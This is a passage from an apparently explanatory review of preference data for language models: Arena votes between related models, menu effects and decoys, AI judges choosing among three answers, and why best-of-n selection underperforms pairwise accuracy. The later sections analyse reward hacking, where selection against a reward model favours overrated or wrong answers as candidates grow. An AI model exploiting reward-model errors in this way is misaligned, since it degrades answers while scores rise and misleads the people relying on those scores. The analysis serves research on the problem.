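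Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that pairwise votes can't determine every correlation. Bakshi and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating only three multipliers, for groups of pairs fixed in advance. Their result also conflicts with a simple version of Xing's attention model, in which voters overlook small differences, so votes between near-copies are less decisive. Voters do call more ties between related models (44% for versions and 43% for sizes) than between unrelated models (35%). But when they pick a winner, they agree on it more than the scores predict.

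### Ties, timing and wording

The main analysis leaves out ties, and this choice affects the result for versions more than any other. The table shows how the multipliers change under different assumptions.

| Analysis of the 2023–24 votes | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, without ties | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
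| Separate scores for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Without each model's first four weeks | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Programming prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Same mix of prompts as unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

Timing doesn't appear to explain the effect. Arena shows a new model often in its first weeks, frequently against its predecessor, and both the voters and the models can change later, but the multipliers hardly change when each model has a separate score for every week. Unrelated models that entered Arena within two weeks of each other have a multiplier of 0.99, so a shared launch date doesn't produce the effect.

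To see what makes related models behave like near-copies, the researchers compared the text of their answers. They measured similarity of wording by counting shared words, giving rare words more weight. In the 2025 votes, an increase of one standard deviation in this measure made votes 1.12 times as decisive. Once the researchers accounted for wording, knowing how the models were related added almost nothing to the prediction of decisiveness. In a smaller set of votes from 2024, similar formatting predicted decisiveness better than similar wording did, mostly because of bulleted and numbered lists. The relation between the models still mattered in that set.

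In both sets, similarity in meaning predicts less than surface similarity. That could matter for best-of-n sampling, where the candidates tend to share one model's style even if they differ on the facts. But these are correlations, and whatever makes related models write alike also makes them alike in other ways.

### What the multipliers change in practice

Correcting for related models hardly changes the leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues found that the correction moved the average model by 2.2 points on Arena's rating scale and no model by more than 8. No two versions or sizes of a model swapped places. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and these votes largely determine the scores.

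The predicted odds between related models change more. On held-out votes, ordinary scores put these odds about 9% too close to even on the log-odds scale, and the multipliers roughly halved that error. A full correction with four to six extra parameters also predicted individual votes better, but mostly because it allowed for more ties between related models.

It is unclear whether the correction works for new models. The researchers estimated it from the 2023–24 votes and applied it unchanged to related models in the 2025 votes. The log-probability given to the actual winner rose by 0.14 thousandths of a nat per vote, with an interval from −2.92 to +1.68, so the correction may have helped or hurt. Even a perfect multiplier would gain little here, because the predicted log-odds between related models are typically about 0.5, and making them 10% larger moves the predicted win rate by only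 about one percentage point.

A lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one can avoid the problem by comparing them directly. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 decisive votes between the two gave the win rate to within about 3 points. An estimate from votes comparing each version with other models stayed about 2.5 points off, no matter how many votes were used.

For reward models, the most relevant comparison is between two answers that one language model wrote to the same prompt. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in a 2020 dataset of 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. Pairs of summaries from one model had a multiplier of 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24), but it was 1.02 in the part of the data meant for training reward models. Votes were also less decisive when two summaries were closer in meaning, whereas similarity made votes on Arena more decisive.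 The researchers call the test inconclusive, so their Arena result may not apply to reward models.

### Why two-answer votes can't test IIA

Arena's votes can test the product rule, which links the odds from three separate pairs, but they can't test IIA because no voter sees a third answer.

The two conditions are connected, though. On a menu of three, the odds are ratios of three shares, so they always satisfy the product rule. If the odds from separate pairs don't satisfy it, at least one pair's odds must change when the same people choose from all three answers to the same prompts. But the pairwise votes don't show which odds change, or in which direction. The product rule can also hold when IIA fails, as in the example of "dog", "cat" and "feline", where every pair ties.

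The nested logit predicts specific shares for the larger menu. When two options share a nest, their multiplier is $1/\lambda$, so a multiplier of 1.37 means a dissimilarity parameter of 0.73. If two versions of one model and an unrelated model all had the same score, the unrelated model would be chosen 38% of the time when all three were offered, compared with 33% under Luce's rule. Other choice models fit the same pairwise votes but predict different shares, so finding out which is right requires offering people all three answers together.

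### Three-answer menus with AI judges

Bakshi and colleagues did this with AI judges. Eight language models answered 200 prompts from Arena, and four others judged the answers: GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. The judges saw two or three anonymous answers at a time and picked the best, making 138,400 judgements in total. The researchers rotated the order of the answers, because AI judges often favour certain positions.

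Each test involved two related models, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and an outsider, $T$, from another lab. The researchers compared the odds of $T$ against $S_1$ on two menus. One also included $S_2$, and the other replaced it with $U$, an unrelated model of about the same strength:

$$\delta=\log\frac{P(T\mid\{S_1,S_2,T\})}{P(S_1\mid\{S_1,S_2,T\})}-\log\frac{P(T\mid\{S_1,U,T\})}{P(S_1\mid\{S_1,U,T\})}.$$

Under IIA, $\delta$ is zero. If $S_2$ takes votes mainly from $S_1$, as the second long answer does in the Oppenheimer example, $\delta$ is positive.

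Across all prompts, the average shift in log-odds was +0.10, with an interval from +0.05 to +0.16, and it was positive for every judge. A shift of 0.10 would change an even split between $T$ and $S_1$ to about 52.5 to 47.5. An exact copy would change the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, a shift of 0.69, so these related models produced about a seventh of the effect of exact copies.

Part of the shift may come from combining different prompts. Suppose that $S_1$ and $S_2$ are both good at programming and bad at everything else, and that the judges follow Luce's rule on every prompt. On programming prompts, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are each three times as strong as $T$ and $U$, and on other prompts they are a third as strong. If half the prompts are about programming, the shares (invented here) are as follows:

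| Menu | Share of | Programming | Other prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_1$, $U$, $T$ | $S_1$ | 60% | 14% | 37% |
| | $T$ | 20% | 43% | 31% |
| $S_1$, $S_2$, $T$ | $S_1$ | 43% | 20% | 31% |
| | $T$ | 14% | 60% | 37% |

On programming prompts, the odds of $S_1$ against $T$ are 3:1 on both menus, and on other prompts they are 1:3 on both. Over all prompts, however, people choose $S_1$ more often than $T$ when the menu includes $U$, and less often when $S_2$ replaces $U$. IIA therefore fails for the average over prompts even though it holds for each prompt.

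When Bakshi and colleagues compared the odds within each prompt, the shift fell to +0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.09. This smaller figure is the relevant one for best-of-n selection, which chooses among answers to a single prompt. The shift was +0.12 and clearly above zero for two of the judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, but slightly negative and uncertain for the other two. There is therefore little evidence of a general effect, though the first two judges do seem to be affected.

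Claude Haiku 5.5 also gave an odd result with models of different sizes. The fitted dissimilarity parameter was 1.21 (interval 1.03 to 1.40), although a nested logit with fixed values doesn't allow a parameter above 1. It was this high because the larger model took votes from the outsider and not from its smaller relative. This might indicate an attraction effect, but it is one result among many and the experiment included no deliberate decoys. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), a preregistered test of an AI decision model called Jev, included decoys and found a similarity effect but no attraction effect.

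### People rating several answers at once

The best human data on larger menus come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, 1,396 of whom went on to talk to chatbots. Each person wrote a prompt and usually saw answers from four different models, out of a pool of 21. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The researchers asked the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not affect the ratings.

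This works as a test of menu dependence, though it was not meant as one, because the models on each menu were chosen at random. Even people who chose their own prompts didn't choose which models answered them. Some people saw an answer from Claude 2.0 alongside one from Claude 2.1, while others saw a Claude 2.0 answer alongside answers from unrelated models.

Bakshi and colleagues reanalysed 7,990 of these opening menus, treating the highest-rated answer as the person's choice. They first checked whether people who rated one model's answer unusually highly also did so for a related model's answer. The correlation was 0.50 between versions of the same model, 0.27 between sizes of the same model, 0.33 between models from the same lab and 0.14 between unrelated models. This pattern would make related answers compete mainly with each other.

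The choices themselves show much less. The table shows how much the log-odds of choosing an outsider over a model changed when the menu also included a relative of that model.

| Relation | Change in log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | +0.17 | −0.06 to +0.39 |
| Sizes of one generation | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| Same lab | +0.04 | −0.09 to +0.16 |
| Claude 2.0 and 2.1 alone | +0.40 | +0.08 to +0.69 |

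Only the last result is clear. The outsider's odds were about 1.5 times as high when both versions of Claude were on the menu. These two models were nearly copies of each other, and in 25 menus they gave exactly the same answer. But PRISM has only two pairs of versions, and the wide interval is consistent with a very small effect. The other two rows suggest that sharing a developer doesn't make two answers similar enough to matter much.

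The Claude result is a similarity effect, which people with fixed tastes could produce, so even that result doesn't show that the menu changed anyone's values. An attraction effect would be hard to detect in PRISM, because nobody wrote answers to be slightly worse copies of others.

### Four answers chosen to differ

Community Alignment is a larger dataset with a different kind of menu. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected 233,319 comparisons in 2025 from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At each turn of a conversation, annotators waited for all four answers, read them and picked the one they personally preferred. They also explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons.

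All four answers came from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. If a developer samples four answers from a model, the answers tend to express the same values. When the researchers tried this with 21 models, on prompts where people's values differ, most sets of four contained no answer that reflected traditional values. The researchers therefore prompted Llama to write several answers at once that represented diverse values. For the first turn, it wrote three answers this way and one ordinary short answer. On later turns, it wrote all four together.

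These menus contain fewer near-copies than those in best-of-n sampling, so similarity effects should be weaker. The larger limitation is that every menu has four answers, so nobody chose between two without seeing the other two. The data therefore can't show whether the other two changed anyone's preference. Seshadri and colleagues' result about menus of a single size applies here too.

An earlier survey by the same team has this problem too, although its design is close to a test of the compromise effect. The researchers showed 15,000 people 20 prompts each. Every prompt came with one answer at each end of a scale of values, such as traditional and secular, a balanced answer in between, and Llama's ordinary answer. In the United States, people chose the ordinary answer 61% of the time. Some people may have chosen the balanced answer because it was in the middle, and others because they liked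 it. To separate these reasons, the researchers would have needed to show some people the balanced answer without one of the extremes.

Community Alignment would still be a good starting point for such an experiment. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same four answers, so researchers already have a rough estimate of the share of people who prefer each answer when all four are shown. They could show new annotators two or three of those answers and see whether the odds of choosing one answer over another change. OpenAI's CoVal dataset, available on Hugging Face, also has four answers per prompt.

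### Would a decoy work in free text?

The closest experiments with people involve web pages and search results. In a 2024 experiment, crowdworkers and language models rated the credibility of web pages about COVID treatments, some with a decoy page present. The decoy contained blatant misinformation, which could make a less obvious piece of misinformation look more credible. This effect appeared in both human and AI ratings, but across more topics and conditions in the AI ratings. It suggests that a bad text can improve the standing of a better one. But a change in credibility ratings is weaker evidence about preferences than a change in choices, because a page can look more credible without anyone preferring it.

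Other researchers have looked for decoy effects in people's ordinary use of search engines. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) analyses records from three user studies to see whether a decoy affects clicks, reading time and ratings of usefulness. An earlier analysis of two datasets had found that people were more likely to click on a document and rate it as useful when the results included a decoy for it. But a search engine chooses its results partly by relevance, so documents with decoys may differ from other documents in ways the analysis misses. Eickhoff's *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* examines several biases, including the decoy effect, in crowdworkers' judgements of the relevance of documents.

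However, there is direct evidence that the attraction effect weakens when words replace numbers. A 1987 experiment found the effect with products described by both numerical ratings and short verbal descriptions. *The Limits of Attraction* repeated the experiment and found the effect again, but it disappeared when the numbers were removed and the descriptions kept. The paper reports a similar pattern with gambles, where the numbers were replaced by a picture. When the chance of winning was given as a percentage, a decoy doubled the share of people choosing a risky gamble, from 14% to 28%. When the chance was shown as part of a wheel, the share barely changed, from 24% to 26%.

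Numbers may matter because they let people compare trade-offs. Suppose three cars cost \$25,000, \$35,000 and \$42,000 and get 25, 35 and 36 miles per gallon. Moving from the first car to the second costs \$1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, and moving from the second to the third costs \$7,000, which makes the second look like good value. A reader can't make the same calculation for the accuracy and clarity of three essays.

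Asking annotators for numerical ratings might therefore create an effect that free text alone would not, though the evidence is mixed. In one experiment, people chose between televisions after seeing photographs of their picture quality. A decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41% when people rated each picture before choosing, but had no significant effect when they rated the pictures afterwards. A similar experiment with gambles found no effect in either order. PRISM's designers recorded a number for each slider position but hid it from participants, in case it influenced their later ratings.

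A decoy effect might occur in text because some flaws are easy to spot. If two answers are nearly identical but one adds a wrong date, a reader who sees them together can tell at once which is better. The padded answer about Oppenheimer has a similarly visible flaw, and its extra length is also a quantity, like the size of an olive-oil bottle. But the wrong date could equally make readers doubt the similar answer without it, as a misshapen arrow seems to have done for a similar sign. Brendl and colleagues say it is unclear why the attraction effect arises only in particular domains, so we can't tell from theory whether a decoy in free text would help or hurt the answer it resembles.

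Attraction effects are probably weaker and less consistent in free text than in experiments with numbers, and some may be reversed. The 9-point average from the original experiments is therefore not a sensible estimate for chatbot answers. A compromise effect may be more likely when the answers differ mainly in length, because readers can see at a glance which one is of middle length.

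## Why is a reward model worse at picking the best of n than at judging pairs?

A reward model is worse at picking the best of n mainly because it has more chances to make a mistake. To judge a pair correctly, it has to score the better answer above only one other, but to pick the best of sixteen, it has to score the best answer above all fifteen others. Accuracy would therefore fall on larger menus even if everyone agreed and nobody's preferences depended on the menu.

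Three other things can also lower best-of-n accuracy. Choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to favor answers that the reward model overrates. People disagree, so no single answer suits them all. And the other candidates may change which answer people prefer, which is menu dependence itself. Low accuracy alone is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

### How systems pick one answer from many

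An ordinary reward model scores each candidate separately, which takes $n$ evaluations, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The order of the candidates matters only if two of them tie for first place.

Other judges only compare answers two at a time. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes one, a language model that writes out its reasons and then names the better of two answers. Picking a single winner with such a judge requires some kind of knockout. Wang and colleagues compare the first answer with the second, keep the winner, compare it with the next answer, and continue until none are left. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a single-elimination tournament instead. Both methods take $n-1$ comparisons.

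If the judge's preferences form a cycle, the winner depends on the order in which it compares the answers. Suppose it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If it compares X and Y first, X wins and then loses to Z. Whichever answer is compared last wins. Scoring each answer separately can't produce a cycle.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measures the problem as the share of sets of three answers that form a cycle. This rate varies with the judge and the material. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the decision model Jev compared every pair among 80 responses from a political science study, and 639 of the 82,160 sets of three (0.8%) formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in about a quarter of the sets. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites work that found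 more cycles among items of similar quality, and candidates from one language model are often similar in quality.

Order also matters without cycles if the judge makes random mistakes. Suppose the best of 16 answers has a 70% chance of winning each comparison, independently of the others. In the one-after-another knockout, it must win 15 comparisons if it starts in first place, so its chance of surviving is only 0.5%. If it enters last, it needs one win, so its chance is 70%. Averaged over random orders, its chance is 15%. In a single-elimination tournament, its chance is 24% because it needs only four wins. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* acknowledges that a strong candidate can be eliminated early in this way, but reports that this was rarely a concern in practice.

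### What 70% on pairs implies for larger menus

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on both pairs and menus of four. Its benchmark contains 1,097 requests, each with four answers written in clearly different styles. For each answer, a language model then wrote a more specific prompt that only that answer suits. In a set defining armed robbery, for example, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request for an explanation for teenagers. A reward model succeeds if it scores the matching answer above the other three.

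The best model that gives each answer a separate score, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was right on 69.97% of pairs and 49.16% of menus of four. Qwen3-235B, a large language model that ranked all four answers together, had the highest accuracy on menus, at 49.27%. Zhou and Li take the gap between pairs and menus as a sign that current reward models can't reliably pick the best of several answers.

But a reward model that is right on 70% of pairs should do about this well on four candidates. If its pairwise accuracy is $p$ and the wrong answers are equally strong, Luce's rule predicts an accuracy on $n$ candidates of

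$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{p/(1-p)+n-1}.$$

With $p=0.7$ the odds are 2.33 to 1, so the right answer wins 2.33/5.33 of the time, or 44%. If the scores instead contain independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the prediction is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\phi(z)\,\Phi\big(z+\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\big)^{n-1}dz,$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. For four candidates this comes to 47%.

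| Candidates | Random choice | Luce's rule | Equal normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 25% | 44% | 47% |
| 16 | 6% | 13% | 19% |

Multiplying the pairwise accuracies gives a much lower figure, $0.7^3$ or 34%. That would be right only if the three comparisons were independent, but they all use the right answer's score. If that score happens to be high, the right answer probably outscores all of the other three.

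The actual results are slightly better than Luce's rule predicts, and this is true of weaker models too:

| Model | Pairs | Four candidates | Luce's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.7% | 39.3% | 35.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% | 29.3% |

One likely reason is that some prompts are easier than others. Suppose a model is right on 90% of pairs for the easier half of the prompts and 50% for the harder half, an average of 70%. Under Luce's rule, it would pick the best of four candidates 75% of the time on the easier prompts and 25% on the harder ones, an average of 50%.

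The drop from 70% to 49% is therefore not evidence of a menu effect. RMGAP couldn't detect a menu effect in people anyway, because the right answer is fixed when the benchmark is built and nobody chooses from the menus.

### Ties and weak scores

Low accuracy can also come from a judge that barely distinguishes between the candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers on a scale from 0 to 100, with four candidates for each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores in the data, but it picked the best of four only 31.6% of the time, against 25% for random choice. It achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice.

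Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. If a prompt is hard, all four answers tend to be poor, so both sets of scores are low. This raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose among the four. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of pairs tied. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for first place, and the system had to choose between them at random. When GPT-5 scored two answers differently, it agreed with the reference on 67.6% of pairs. If ties count as half right, its pairwise accuracy was 55.2%. By Luce's rule, that would give about 29% accuracy at picking the best of four candidates, so a menu effect could explain little of the result.

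Asking for a direct comparison of two answers recovered some of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, 500 of which included a deliberately bad answer, it reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. Landesberg found that the gains were less dependable with four answers to choose from.

### Where the winner comes from

Even a reward model that is right on almost every pair can be a poor selector if its few mistakes are at the top of its range. To see why, suppose a language model could generate unlimited answers to a prompt, and rank them all by score. An answer at quantile $u=0.99$ scores higher than 99% of the others. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ of them at random, so the winner falls below quantile $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. The density of the winner's quantile is therefore

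$$f(u)=n\,u^{n-1},$$

and its average is $n/(n+1)$. With 64 candidates, there is a 47% chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of scores.

If $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of answers at quantile $u$, the expected quality of the winner is

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du,$$

a standard result that Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use to analyse best-of-n sampling. As $n$ grows, $V(n)$ depends more and more on $Q$ near the very top. Average accuracy on pairs depends on the whole range.

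Suppose a reward model ranks 99% of answers perfectly, but the other 1% are the worst answers and get the highest scores because of some trick of wording. The model makes mistakes only on pairs that include one of these bad answers, so its pairwise accuracy is 98%. The table shows how often best-of-n sampling would return one of these bad answers, and how often the winner would be better than a typical answer from the same language model.

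| Candidates | Returns a bad answer | Beats a typical answer | With perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 77% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 82% | 91% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% | 94% |
| 64 | 47% | 52% | 98% |

The last column is $n/(n+1)$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains this kind of limit using $n+1$ draws from the language model, $n$ of which go to best-of-n sampling. The remaining answer is the best of all $n+1$ with probability $1/(n+1)$. Going from 16 to 64 candidates can therefore gain only about 4 points, but in this example it triples the chance of a bad answer.

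### Why more candidates can make the answer worse

Researchers knew about this problem, which they call overoptimization or reward hacking, well before 2025. Gui and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on optimizing against a reward model's scores. Those scores can keep rising while the answers get worse by the standard the reward model is supposed to approximate. Later work found that averaging several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

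Recent theory by Gui and colleagues shows that the effect of adding candidates depends on how often the reward model makes large errors. They treat a score as true quality plus an error independent of quality, and assume that quality has an upper limit. If the errors are normally distributed, adding candidates never makes the expected result worse. An extremely high score then usually belongs to a very good answer whose error also raised its score, because a bad answer would need a much larger error, which is far less likely. With Laplace errors, which are large more often, the benefit levels off. With still heavier tails, huge errors are so common that an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and as candidates are added, the chosen answer eventually becomes no better on average than a random one.

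Picking the highest-scored of n answers can be worse than picking at random if the scoring errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones, even when the errors are normally distributed. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations with such errors, the scorer had a ranking accuracy of 0.83, yet adding candidates eventually made the selected answer worse.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, look at tasks where each answer is right or wrong. Best-of-n sampling then succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one candidate to two helps exactly when the reward model is right on more than half of such pairs. With many candidates, the upper tails of the two groups decide. If scores are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations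 $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong answers, reward hacking occurs when

$$\mu_c>\mu_w\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma_w>\sigma_c.$$

Suppose right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The reward model is right on 71% of pairs. The average top scores in each group are as follows:

| Right and wrong answers, each | Top right answer | Top wrong answer |
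|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 2.65 |
| 64 | 3.34 | 3.52 |
| 256 | 3.82 | 4.23 |

The lead changes at about 27 answers of each kind, although accuracy on pairs is 71% throughout. Yano and colleagues give a formula for the crossover,

$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

but they describe it as an approximation, and here it gives only 7. It is more useful for showing what matters. A larger gap between the means delays the crossover, and a larger difference in spread brings it forward.

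In practice, these failures seem to be concentrated in a few tasks. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five benchmarks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and benchmark, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. All six were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. Eurus-RM-7B did best with two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points less accurate with 32. Three other models, including Nemotron-340B, got worse from the start. Wang and colleagues also found that performance on programming problems fell as the number of candidates grew, for models including Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

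Ordinary ranking accuracy was nearly as good as Gui and colleagues' own measure at predicting which combinations would benefit from a limit on $n$. So although a model with high pairwise accuracy can fail in theory, most of the models that failed here ranked answers poorly overall. These results don't rule out a problem with more than 32 candidates, because errors affecting one answer in a thousand would rarely appear in a pool of 32.

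### When is best-of-n sampling the best method?

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that it is close to optimal if developers choose $n$ well. They define the pairwise error $\varepsilon$ as the rate at which the reward model disagrees with the true ranking on two typical answers from the language model, with a tie in only one of the rankings counting as half an error. They measure success by how often the selected answer beats a typical one. Up to a constant factor, best-of-n sampling falls short of an ideal language model $\pi^*$ by at most

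$$n\,\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon+\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi),\qquad M=\frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon)},$$

where $\pi$ is the language model that writes the candidates. The first term is the cost of reward hacking. It grows with $n$ because an answer can be up to $n$ times as likely to be the winner as to be a single draw, so selection can multiply a rare error by as much as $n$. The second term is the cost of not finding a good enough answer, and falls as $n$ grows. It measures how much of $\pi^*$'s probability goes to answers that $\pi$ writes less than $1/M$ times as often.

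Sriraman and Block also show that no other method of sampling and scoring answers can do much better in the worst case. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n sampling suboptimal, but they measured success by the average true reward and the reward model's accuracy by its squared error. Both measures depend on the size of the rewards, whereas pairwise votes record only which answer is better.

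Developers can't use the theorem to choose $n$ for a particular reward model, because the best $n$ depends on quantities they don't know. Sriraman and Block therefore propose choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction of the candidates. In the example with 1% bad answers, picking one of the top 7 out of 64 would return a bad answer about 9% of the time, compared with 47% for always picking the top-scoring answer. Generating more candidates then does no harm as long as the fraction stays the same, but the developer still has to choose the fraction.

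All of this assumes a single true ranking that doesn't depend on the menu, so neither overoptimization nor the arithmetic requires a menu effect.

### Disagreement and unstable votes

If the test is whether the system returns the answer that an individual would choose, even a perfect reward model can do badly. Suppose answer A beats each of three equally popular rivals 60:40 and people's choices follow Luce's rule. A reward model that always prefers A can agree with only 60% of votes between A and a rival. On the menu of four, A gets 1.5/4.5 of the choices, so the model agrees with a third of people. It has made no mistake, since no other answer would please more of them. (As the red, blue and green example showed, a model trained on pairs may also favour an answer with a high average win rate over the most popular one.)

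Agreement on real preference data can be low. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared answers from HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, and agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The dataset's researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time. Some of this disagreement probably reflects different tastes, but people may also have been careless or had no firm preference.

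The rest of Wu's experiment suggests that many of these preferences are not firm. Each person made 20 comparisons. After some of them, the person saw the answer they had chosen and had to explain why they preferred it. Four times, the answer shown was secretly the one they had rejected. People missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One person had chosen an answer that mentioned the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, the person praised it as specific and accurate.

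Psychologists had previously found this effect, called choice blindness, with photographs of faces. It suggests that asking annotators to justify their votes won't catch many errors. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swaps came after people had voted. Some people may also have forgotten which unfamiliar text they had picked, since the page showed only one answer, and some explanations still matched the original choice.

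Wu then tested how wrong labels affect reward models by randomly reversing between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF before training. With 10% reversed, pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% reversed, the smaller of two models still had an accuracy above 61%. Wu also generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had the reward models pick from them, and used a model trained on the original labels to judge the picks. Best-of-n sampling helped less as more labels were reversed. At 50% it didn't help at all, although the reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising with the number of candidates.

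In Wu's experiments, corrupting less than half of the labels made selection worse while changing pairwise accuracy much less, though the judge was another reward model, not a person. Selection became useless only when 50% of the labels were corrupted, which makes them pure noise, and by then pairwise accuracy had also fallen to chance. The results therefore don't fully support Wu's claim that corrupted labels can ruin selection without showing up in pairwise accuracy.

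There is also a reason to expect some resistance to random errors. If a fraction $s$ of labels is reversed, a win rate of $p$ becomes

$$p'=(1-s)\,p+s\,(1-p).$$

Reversing 10% of labels at random turns a 70:30 split into 66:34, and reversing 30% turns it into 58:42. The order of the answers stays the same until half the labels are reversed, so with unlimited data, best-of-n sampling would still return the same answer. With limited data, the smaller differences are harder to learn, especially between close answers. Wu found that reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed what the model learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left most of it intact. People are probably least sure of their votes on close pairs, so real errors may do more damage than random ones.

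### A decoy that changes the best answer

A menu effect can cause a failure even if the reward model matches every pairwise vote perfectly. Return to the Oppenheimer question, and suppose that the short answer, B, beats the long one, A, by 55:45. The reward model gives B a score 0.20 higher, since $\log(55/45)=0.20$. Now the candidates also include D, a padded version of the long answer that hardly anyone would choose, and suppose that its presence adds 0.5 to A's log-odds against B:

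$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=-0.20+0.5=0.30.$$

With D added, people who choose A or B favour A by 57:43. If D takes 2% of the choices, A gets 56% and B gets 42%. Adding D has raised A's share from 45% to 56%, which breaks regularity, so differences in taste can't explain it. But the reward model still picks B. A knockout of pairwise comparisons would also pick B if the judge sided with the majority on each pair, because the judge would compare A and B without seeing D.

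The decoy changes the winner here only because the original vote was close. A shift of 0.5 can change the winner only if B's lead was smaller than 62:38. The decoys in Simonson's experiments, where options came with numerical ratings, had a larger effect, enough to overturn a lead of up to 76:24. Bakshi and colleagues found an average shift of only 0.10 with AI judges, and it was a similarity effect, so it wouldn't favour A in this example.

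Whether returning B is a mistake also depends on what the system is for, since the user may see only one answer.

### What data would separate the causes?

A benchmark that reports only pairwise and best-of-n accuracy can't separate them. Each needs a different kind of data:

| Possible cause | Data needed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Accuracy on pairs and on menus of several sizes, using the same candidates | Accuracy falls about as fast as the pairs predict |
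| Overrated answers | A reliable check of every candidate on its own, such as running its code | The top-scoring answers are worse than those just below them |
| Disagreement | Many people's choices from the same menu, with some people choosing twice | People differ from one another but repeat their own choices |
| Menu dependence | Votes between A and B, and choices from A, B and D, by randomly assigned groups | A's share rises when D is added |

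The test for menu dependence doesn't need a reward model, and if one made the choices, its scoring errors could look like a change in people's preferences. Researchers should check A's share of choices as well as the odds between A and B, because near-copies of an answer can change those odds even when nobody's preferences change.

Existing datasets cover parts of the first three rows. RMGAP has pairs and menus of four, Gui and colleagues' programming problems have answers that a computer can check, and Community Alignment has many people's choices from the same menus. None of them has the data in the last row.

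## What happens when reward models learn from choices among several answers?

A reward model can learn more from each prompt if annotators see several answers, but it can also end up giving the less popular kind of answer a higher score. This can happen even if everyone's preferences stay fixed, when training relies on Luce's rule and some of the answers are near-copies of one another. Whether it does depends on what annotators record about each menu and how developers turn those records into scores.

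### From a menu to a training loss

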